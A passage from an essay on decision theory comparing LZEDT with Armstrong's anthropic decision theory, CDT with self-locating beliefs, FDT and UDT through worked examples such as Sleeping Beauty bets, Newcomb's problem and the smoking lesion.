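Anthropic decision theory, Armstrong's own proposal, doesn't use self-locating probabilities. It uses what he calls a linking, a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if both agents believing it makes it true. If two identical agents both believe they will choose alike, they reason from the same premise and do choose alike. If they both believe they will choose differently, they still choose alike, so the belief is false.

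An agent following the theory adopts self-confirming linkings with any other agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility using the worlds' ordinary probabilities, without updating them on its own existence. In Sleeping Beauty, this gives the same thresholds as LZEDT for each set of values.

LZEDT and Armstrong's theory treat non-identical agents differently. Suppose each copy has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at an extra 5p. The copies can still link their decisions at prices below £2/3, where both would buy anyway, and above £2/3 plus 5p, where neither would. Between those prices, believing that they will choose alike would not make it true, so they can't adopt that belief. An LZEDT agent would estimate how strongly the two choices correlate. Armstrong's agents can create a correlation by agreeing to reason from it, but he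 leaves open how agents with different goals should divide the gains.

### Three coloured rooms

Unlike self-sampling, LZEDT has the agent take into account worlds that contain no copies of it. This could make the agent lose a unit in One Button Per World, but it saves the agent money in a case from Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015).

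Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again without remembering the first awakening. A fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if the second coin lands on "opposite".

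| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Bets in white or black rooms | −24 | +9 and +9 | +9 and +9 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Sunday's bet has an expected gain of 1, so she takes it. If she then wakes in a white room, she rules out the last column and gives the other three a credence of 1/3 each, whether she is a halfer or a thirder. Under EDT, accepting here is strong evidence that she also accepts in black rooms, since the two situations are symmetrical. She therefore values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts. She reasons the same way in a black room, so she is certain to lose 2 overall.

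Her mistake is that she counts what she does in black rooms but has excluded the one world where accepting in a black room loses money. Under LZEDT, the l-zombie sees white in all four worlds, each with a probability of 1/4. If its choice is evidence about both colours, accepting is worth 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3. If it is evidence only about white rooms, accepting is worth (−24 + 9 + 9 + 0)/4 = −1.5. The agent declines in both cases. (The symmetry helps here. When an umbrella habit linked quite different situations, LZEDT could still go wrong.)

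An EDT agent could escape by assuming that its choice in a white room gives no evidence about its choices in black rooms. Conitzer finds this hard to accept. If you see Kim be kind to someone on her left, you would normally expect her to be kind to someone on her right too.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, build this assumption into their version of EDT. They pair that version with double halving, on which Beauty's credence in heads stays at 1/2 even after she learns that it is Monday. The strategy that looks best beforehand is then always an equilibrium, meaning the agent never has a reason to depart from it. The same is true of CDT with thirding.

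### Can CDT do as well by adjusting its beliefs?

CDT avoids the trap with the coloured rooms. If Beauty considers only the present bet, it is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) proved that thirders who follow CDT get the best expected total whenever the payoffs from separate awakenings add up and no choice affects later awakenings.

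CDT can fail even without a coin toss when the total payoff isn't a sum of separate payoffs for each choice. In one of Conitzer's examples, Beauty wakes three times and presses left or right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If she assumes that her other two choices match each other, pressing right now always adds $100, so she presses right every time and gets $100. Under LZEDT, she compares $200 for always pressing left with $100 for always pressing right, and presses left.

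She could do better still by pressing right with a probability of about 0.15 at each awakening, which is worth about $221. An agent that follows LZEDT can find this strategy only if it treats the probability as its choice, because the l-zombie's dice roll is no evidence about anyone else's roll.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, studied CDT agents that believe they might be someone's prediction of them. In Newcomb's problem, one can model a demon who is right 75% of the time as tossing a coin. On heads she decides at random whether to fill the black box, and on tails she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. A CDT agent who is a thirder then assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation. Its expected gain from taking one box instead of two is 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000,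 or about $332,667, so it takes one box.

Cooper and colleagues proved that the method extends well beyond this case. If the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, there are always suitable beliefs that make the best prior policy stable under CDT, meaning that an agent that expects to follow it has no reason to deviate. If the behaviour jumps, in some cases no reasonable self-locating beliefs work. LZEDT doesn't require smoothness, because an agent can condition on a policy even if the predictor's response to it jumps.

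Stability is also a weak guarantee. In one of their examples, a prisoner's dilemma with a twin who faces the choice twice, three policies are stable: never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time, and cooperating about 88% of the time. The third has the highest expected utility of any possible policy, about 2.19, and the second has the lowest, about 1.68. A CDT agent can't use the theory to predict which of the three it will follow.

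### Should copies count equally?

Both self-sampling and self-indication treat you as equally likely to be any of the observers you might be in a given world. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, a 2026 draft by Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, examines what follows if the best cosmology implies that most beings with your exact evidence are short-lived, hallucinating Boltzmann brains. If you are equally likely to be any of these beings, you must either reject the cosmology or conclude that you are probably hallucinating.

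The alternative is to be biased against being deceived, but that conflicts with ordinary beliefs about chance. Imagine that one person lives on Monday in a green room and then dies. A fair coin then determines who lives on Tuesday. Tails creates someone in another green room, while heads creates someone in a white room under green light, who is deceived about the room's colour. Suppose you give a deceived person a tenth of the weight of an undeceived one in the same world, and think that if it is Monday, the coming toss is fair. The heads world has a weight of 1 + 0.1 and the tails world 1 + 1. Before considering any evidence, you must give heads a probability of 1.1/3.1, or about 35%, although the coin is fair. If you give the deceived person no weight, the probability is the thirder's 1/3.

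An agent that follows LZEDT can keep the coin's probability at 50%, because it never divides a world's probability among the people in it. It also doesn't need to assume that it is unlikely to be a Boltzmann brain. Such a brain might make the same choice as the l-zombie, but it lasts only a moment, so the choice would have almost no effect. If the agent also wants to know how likely it is to be such a brain, it has to choose between indifference and bias, like anyone else.

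## Does the device work outside evidential decision theory, and is it new?

The l-zombie affects the physical world only through correlation, which CDT ignores. Suppose an agent in One Button Per World follows CDT and is certain that it is the l-zombie. It imagines setting the l-zombie's action from outside and asks what that would cause, and the answer is always nothing. If it thinks each physical agent will press with probability p, it gets the same expected utility whether the l-zombie presses or refrains:

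0.5 × p × 1 + 0.5 × p × (−50) = −24.5p.

In *Naturalized induction*, Oesterheld calls this theory "LZCDT" and points out that an agent following it would be indifferent between all possible actions.

Making the agent less certain doesn't help. If it assigns 99% probability to being the l-zombie, that 99% adds the same amount to the value of every action, so the remaining 1% determines the choice. To choose, the agent would need a bridge to divide that 1% among the physical processes it might be.

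Oesterheld concludes that CDT works only with bridges, because a CDT agent has to believe it might be X to control what X does. So a CDT agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem because it might be the demon's simulation will take both if the demon instead predicts equally well from a psychological profile. A commenter on the post mentions Stuart Armstrong's view that how the demon makes its prediction shouldn't matter. It doesn't matter under LZEDT, provided the prediction is equally good evidence of what the agent does.

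### Logical causes

Oesterheld mentions that, to rescue the causal version, one could "tamper with the definition of causality" so that the l-zombie "logically causes" the choices of the agent's physical instantiations. Setting the l-zombie's action to "press" would then make the physical agents press too. As he understood it, most people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute preferred a theory of this kind.

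FDT is the best-developed example. If F is the mathematical function that the agent's decision computes, the rule is

FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(w | do(F(o) = a)) · U(w).

*Functional Decision Theory* names two differences between FDT and CDT. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of a function instead of on a physical act. It also responds to an observation by changing which output it intervenes on, while a CDT agent updates. LZEDT uses the observation as FDT does, so the four theories fit into a small table.

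| | Update on o, then evaluate a physical act | Evaluate the program's output for o |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the choice as evidence | EDT | LZEDT |
| Treat the choice as an intervention | CDT | FDT |

FDT doesn't need an l-zombie, because the function itself is the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between a function and the things that vary with it "subjunctive dependence". For example, two calculators' answers to the same sum both depend on that sum in this way. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours have no such connection, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

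The usual example of why this matters is the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time. Smoking is worth 1,000 and avoiding cancer 1,000,000. Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. The chance of cancer is 89.2% for smokers and 10.8% for non-smokers. An agent that takes its choice as evidence in the simplest way values smoking at 1,000 + 108,000 = 109,000 and refraining at 892,000, so it refrains. Under FDT, the lesion doesn't depend on the agent's decision function, so the chance of cancer is the same either way and smoking is better by 1,000.

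LZEDT will normally agree with FDT here. The lesion works through a craving, which is part of the observation the l-zombie receives. Once the agent has noticed the craving, its response gives it no further evidence about the lesion. Defenders of EDT make much the same point, and Oesterheld doesn't think such problems refute EDT.

The case is harder if the lesion changes a person's decision rule instead of their desires. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) suggests that the debate should focus on this version, which lies between the ordinary smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem. It defends smoking and argues that FDT should recommend it too. LZEDT's recommendation depends on which program the l-zombie runs, a question that the Coin Flip Creation problem also left open. If the l-zombie runs the same program in every world, its choice is no evidence about the lesion, and the agent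 smokes. If it runs whatever program the lesion has produced in each world, refraining is evidence of not having the lesion, and the agent refrains.

### Do the arrows need a bridge?

To apply FDT, an agent needs a graph with arrows from the function to everything that depends on it. For Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares draw one arrow to the agent's act and another to the demon's prediction. They take such graphs as given and call the question of how to discover the arrows "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. Levinstein and Soares likewise say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that a full version of the theory will need an account of "algorithmic similarity".

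In One Button Per World, the right choice depends on whether there is an arrow from the function to agent 2's button. Pressing is worth −24.5 if there is and +0.5 if there isn't, so the agent should press only if its credence in the arrow is below 2%. Ordinary EDT had the same threshold, but for the credence that agent 2 counts as you.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about where the arrows go. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the two calculators run different algorithms. If the foreigners use it to mark positive numbers, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which is right. Whether a demon's simulation runs your algorithm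 would then also be a matter of interpretation, and FDT would recommend one box on one interpretation and two on another.

The example is less damaging than it looks. Whatever the minus sign means, anyone who sees our calculator show 15 can tell that the foreign one will show −15 for the same sum. FDT needs both displays to depend on the sum, and they can do so even if the calculators run different algorithms. Dai had already allowed for this in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where an agent's choice can have consequences for a program that returns only the first digit of the agent's output, or that matches the agent on only some inputs.

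MacAskill, however, expects his objection to apply to any account of dependence, and there is a better argument for that than the calculator example. FDT has to distinguish correlations that come from a shared function from those that don't. We usually test for dependence by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes, but nobody can change what 6 + 9 comes to. Oesterheld's complaint that no test could settle bridges therefore applies to FDT's claims about dependence too. An LZEDT agent has less to decide, because it counts any correlation that remains after it considers everything it knows about its own reasoning.

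The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asks whether changing my algorithm would change yours if you were my brother, an almost exact copy of me, or the next version of the same language model. Under LZEDT, the question is instead how much I can learn about your choice from mine, which is hard to estimate but can be anything from nothing to everything.

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice changes too suddenly. Suppose a physical process makes some people take one box and also puts money in their black boxes. If nobody examines the process, FDT treats the correlation as merely statistical and recommends taking two boxes. If instead somebody examines the process, sees that it will make you take one box, and fills the black box for that reason, FDT presumably recommends taking one box. In a series of cases between these two, the person examining the process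 understands less and less of what they are doing, and at some point a tiny difference must reverse the advice.

Every theory that compares expected utilities switches its recommendation at some point, but normally the options are almost equally good there. If an arrow representing dependence appears all at once, the value of taking one box jumps by nearly a million. Defenders of FDT could say that the dependence grows gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a predictor's imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it, but they don't say how to measure its strength. LZEDT measures it with conditional probabilities, so the value of taking one box changes smoothly.

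LZEDT has no advantage over FDT in another of MacAskill's cases, where the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Nobody is running the agent's algorithm, so FDT recommends taking both boxes, although the appeal of taking one was a large part of the motivation for FDT. Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT could accept this recommendation. An LZEDT agent also takes both boxes if it knows that the predictor looked only at its nationality, because its choice is then no evidence about the prediction.

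People who think that minds are computations may reply that they already need facts about which computations are running, for example to say which systems can suffer. That is a reasonable answer for someone who hopes to solve the bridge problem, but it doesn't help Oesterheld much, because he turned to the l-zombie out of doubt that such facts exist.

### Supposing that a function had a different output

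Like LZEDT, FDT relies on mathematically impossible suppositions, because the agent has to ask what would happen if a function that returns A returned B instead. Schwarz says in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that we have no good model of them. Mathematicians do suppose, for example, that there is a largest prime, but they do it to derive a contradiction. If anything follows from a falsehood, then the black box would have been empty if FDT had recommended two boxes, but it would also have contained a million and a round square.

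Supposing that the function returns B may also make the agent's probabilities break the usual laws. She presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing this, and basic arithmetic may entail that the function returns A.

Schwarz also asks whether an agent considering its response to one input can assume that its responses to other inputs stay the same. Suppose a sensor reads "rain" or "sun", and FDT recommends taking an umbrella only when it reads "rain". If the agent can't hold its response to "rain" fixed when it supposes that it takes the umbrella on "sun", it may carry an umbrella on sunny days because umbrellas are useful on rainy ones. LZEDT can recommend the same to an agent with fixed umbrella habits. Whether the agent can hold its other responses fixed depends on how somebody draws the graph under FDT, and on what the agent believes about its own program under LZEDT.

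Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with an ordinary one, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses B". Kocurek, who prefers CDT, develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. "My algorithm" can refer to whatever algorithm the agent has in each possible world, and since these algorithms differ, it is possible for "my algorithm" to return B. This works for people, who rarely know what their algorithm is. But an AI that has read its own source code might stay certain of its algorithm whatever it supposes, and then the supposition is impossible again. Kocurek thinks even this case is manageable, because we can understand the agent as shifting the meaning of its own terms while the probabilities a theorist assigns to it still obey the usual laws.

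Kocurek's first solution is a poor fit for anyone trying to avoid bridges, because it requires finding the agent in each world and working out which algorithm it runs there. In a world with no recognizable agent, "my algorithm" refers to nothing. Naming a single fixed function avoids the search, but then the supposition is impossible.

LZEDT uses a fixed program too, but it conditions on the program's output instead of intervening on it. Conditioning makes sense while the agent is unsure what its program will return, but fails when the agent can prove the output, as in the 5-and-10 problem. *Functional Decision Theory* describes nearly the same rule in a footnote, as an "evidential version of FDT". Yudkowsky and Soares didn't adopt it because they lacked a formal definition of conditional probability that works for false mathematical statements.

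One of Schwarz's counterexamples to FDT also applies to LZEDT. A man is deciding whether to have a child, knowing that it would make him miserable. He would rather exist miserably than not exist. Suppose there is an even chance that his father faced the same choice and reasoned as he does, and that otherwise his father would have had a child anyway. Suppose also that never existing is worth 0 to the man, a miserable life 60 and a contented life 100. Under LZEDT, having the child is worth 60 and not having it is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50, so he has the child. Under CDT, his choice can't affect whether he exists, so he doesn't have the child and gets 100.

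A reader told Schwarz that the story contradicts itself if every father reasons this way, because the first father would have had no reason to have a child. Schwarz replied that he never meant it to be certain that the father reasoned this way. If there is an even chance that he did, the story is consistent and the man still chooses to be miserable. A comment on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts that result, on the grounds that having the child has the higher expected value.

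### What Wei Dai had already proposed

In the comments on *Naturalized induction*, Dai wrote that the original version of UDT already dealt with the problem this way, and asked what advantages LZEDT was supposed to have.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* had treated the physical world as a program that runs the agent's program, S, somewhere inside it. In its version of the counterfactual mugging, the world program runs S itself if the coin lands one way, and Omega's predictor on S if it lands the other. The agent asks how the world program would run if S gave one answer or the other, without asking which part of that program it is.

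Dai added that he had meant UDT to be a variant of EDT in which the "action" is that this source code implements a certain policy. He knew that researchers at the institute mostly preferred a causal variant, but he thought the evidential one was simpler and wanted to keep it until somebody showed conclusively that it wasn't good enough. LZEDT seemed more complex to him than UDT, and he didn't see that it solved any more problems.

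He was right about the complexity, since the LZEDT formula works just as well without the l-zombie. Oesterheld conceded much of the rest. He knew that UDT and similar theories avoid bridges in this way, but not that Dai preferred a purely evidential version. He still saw three differences, concerning policies, formal specification and mathematical facts.

**Policies.** Suppose two copies of an agent are in separate rooms. One sees the number 1, the other sees 2, and each has to say A or B. They get $10 each if their answers differ and nothing if they match. Under LZEDT, the agent evaluates its response to the number it has seen. If it expects to reason the same way about the other number, either answer is evidence that the other copy gives the same one, so both answers look worthless. If the agent breaks ties alphabetically, both copies say A and get nothing.

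An agent that compares whole policies has four to choose from.

| Answer to 1 | Answer to 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best, but both copies settle the tie in the same way and so pick the same policy. Each then looks up the answer for its own number, and together they get $20. Dai's first version of UDT had the same flaw as LZEDT, and he fixed it in 2010. McAllister writes the improved rule as

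EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where f is a complete policy, E is a way that all the world programs might run, and M(f, E) is how likely the agent thinks E is if it implements f. LZEDT could copy this by conditioning on the l-zombie's responses to every possible observation. The number of policies grows very quickly, though. If an observation consists of just 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 1,048,576 possible observations, and with two actions the number of policies has more than 315,000 digits.

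The values of M come from the mathematical intuition module, which Dai left unspecified. If the two copies use Dai's first version of UDT, their payoff depends on what the module leads each to expect. If the copy that sees 1 expects the other to say B, and the copy that sees 2 expects the other to say A, they say A and B respectively and get $20. If both expect A, both say B and get nothing.

Oesterheld granted that UDT would be as easy to specify as LZEDT if UDT is the updateless, evidential theory. Even if it isn't, LZEDT's advantage seems slight, because an LZEDT agent gets its expectations about the other copy from its prior, and a badly chosen prior can mislead it just as a badly chosen module can.

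LZEDT isn't updateless about mathematics, which matters when Omega replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Suppose Omega asks you for the usual $100 if the digit is odd and pays the usual $10,000 if it is even. If p is your probability that the digit is even, the expected value of paying is 10,000p − 100(1 − p) dollars, so you should pay when p is above about 1%. If you have no idea what the digit is, p is 1/2, so you should pay.

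Once you have calculated that the digit is odd, p drops to zero and you refuse to pay. An agent that is also updateless about mathematics would keep using the earlier value of p, so it would pay. It isn't clear whether Dai's original theory goes this far, because he didn't say how much the module is allowed to work out before the agent chooses.

Taken literally, LZEDT also treats the same fact differently depending on how you learn it. If Omega tells you the digit is odd, or you read it on a calculator's display, that is an observation, which the l-zombie receives in every world, so p remains 1/2 and you pay. If you work the digit out in your head, you refuse. For a machine that does its arithmetic on a separate chip, the choice could depend on whether the chip counts as part of the agent, which is close to the question the l-zombie was supposed to make unnecessary.

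Oesterheld told Dai that these differences weren't his main reason for writing the post. He thought LZEDT was equivalent to the most natural theory that combines EDT with choosing a program's output, and that people at the institute had already considered that theory, but his motive was new. He thought others had abandoned EDT mainly because of problems like the smoking lesion, whereas he was content with EDT's answers to those problems and wanted to change it only because of the bridge problem. He acknowledged that some of the motivations for UDT that Dai had listed in 2012 were related, and he thought the two lines of reasoning might well lead to the same theory.

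### Is any decision theory objectively correct?

Oesterheld had accepted that the bridge problem leads to some relativism about decision theories, because they may be starting points that nobody can justify, like priors, axioms and goals. The reader who had raised the issue thought that starting points can still be correct, and gave three examples. The axiom that a statement can't be both true and false in the same way is the most convincing, because any attempt to prove it would have to assume it. Another example was the prior that gives 1/3 to each of three possibilities when nothing favours any of them. But this doesn't settle which possibilities to treat as equal, which is what halfers and thirders disagree about in Sleeping Beauty. The reader's example of an objective goal was continuing to exist, because everything that exists tends to go on existing. But a rock also goes on existing,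 and it doesn't follow that the rock has a goal or that anyone ought to share it.

The case for relativism is also weaker against LZEDT than against the theories Oesterheld was criticizing. If there is no fact about whether agent 2 is you, ordinary EDT has no definite answer in One Button Per World. Under LZEDT, people who disagree about whether agent 2 is you can still agree on how strongly her choice correlates with yours, and therefore on whether you should press, as long as you don't care which agent is you. They could still disagree about whether to follow LZEDT.
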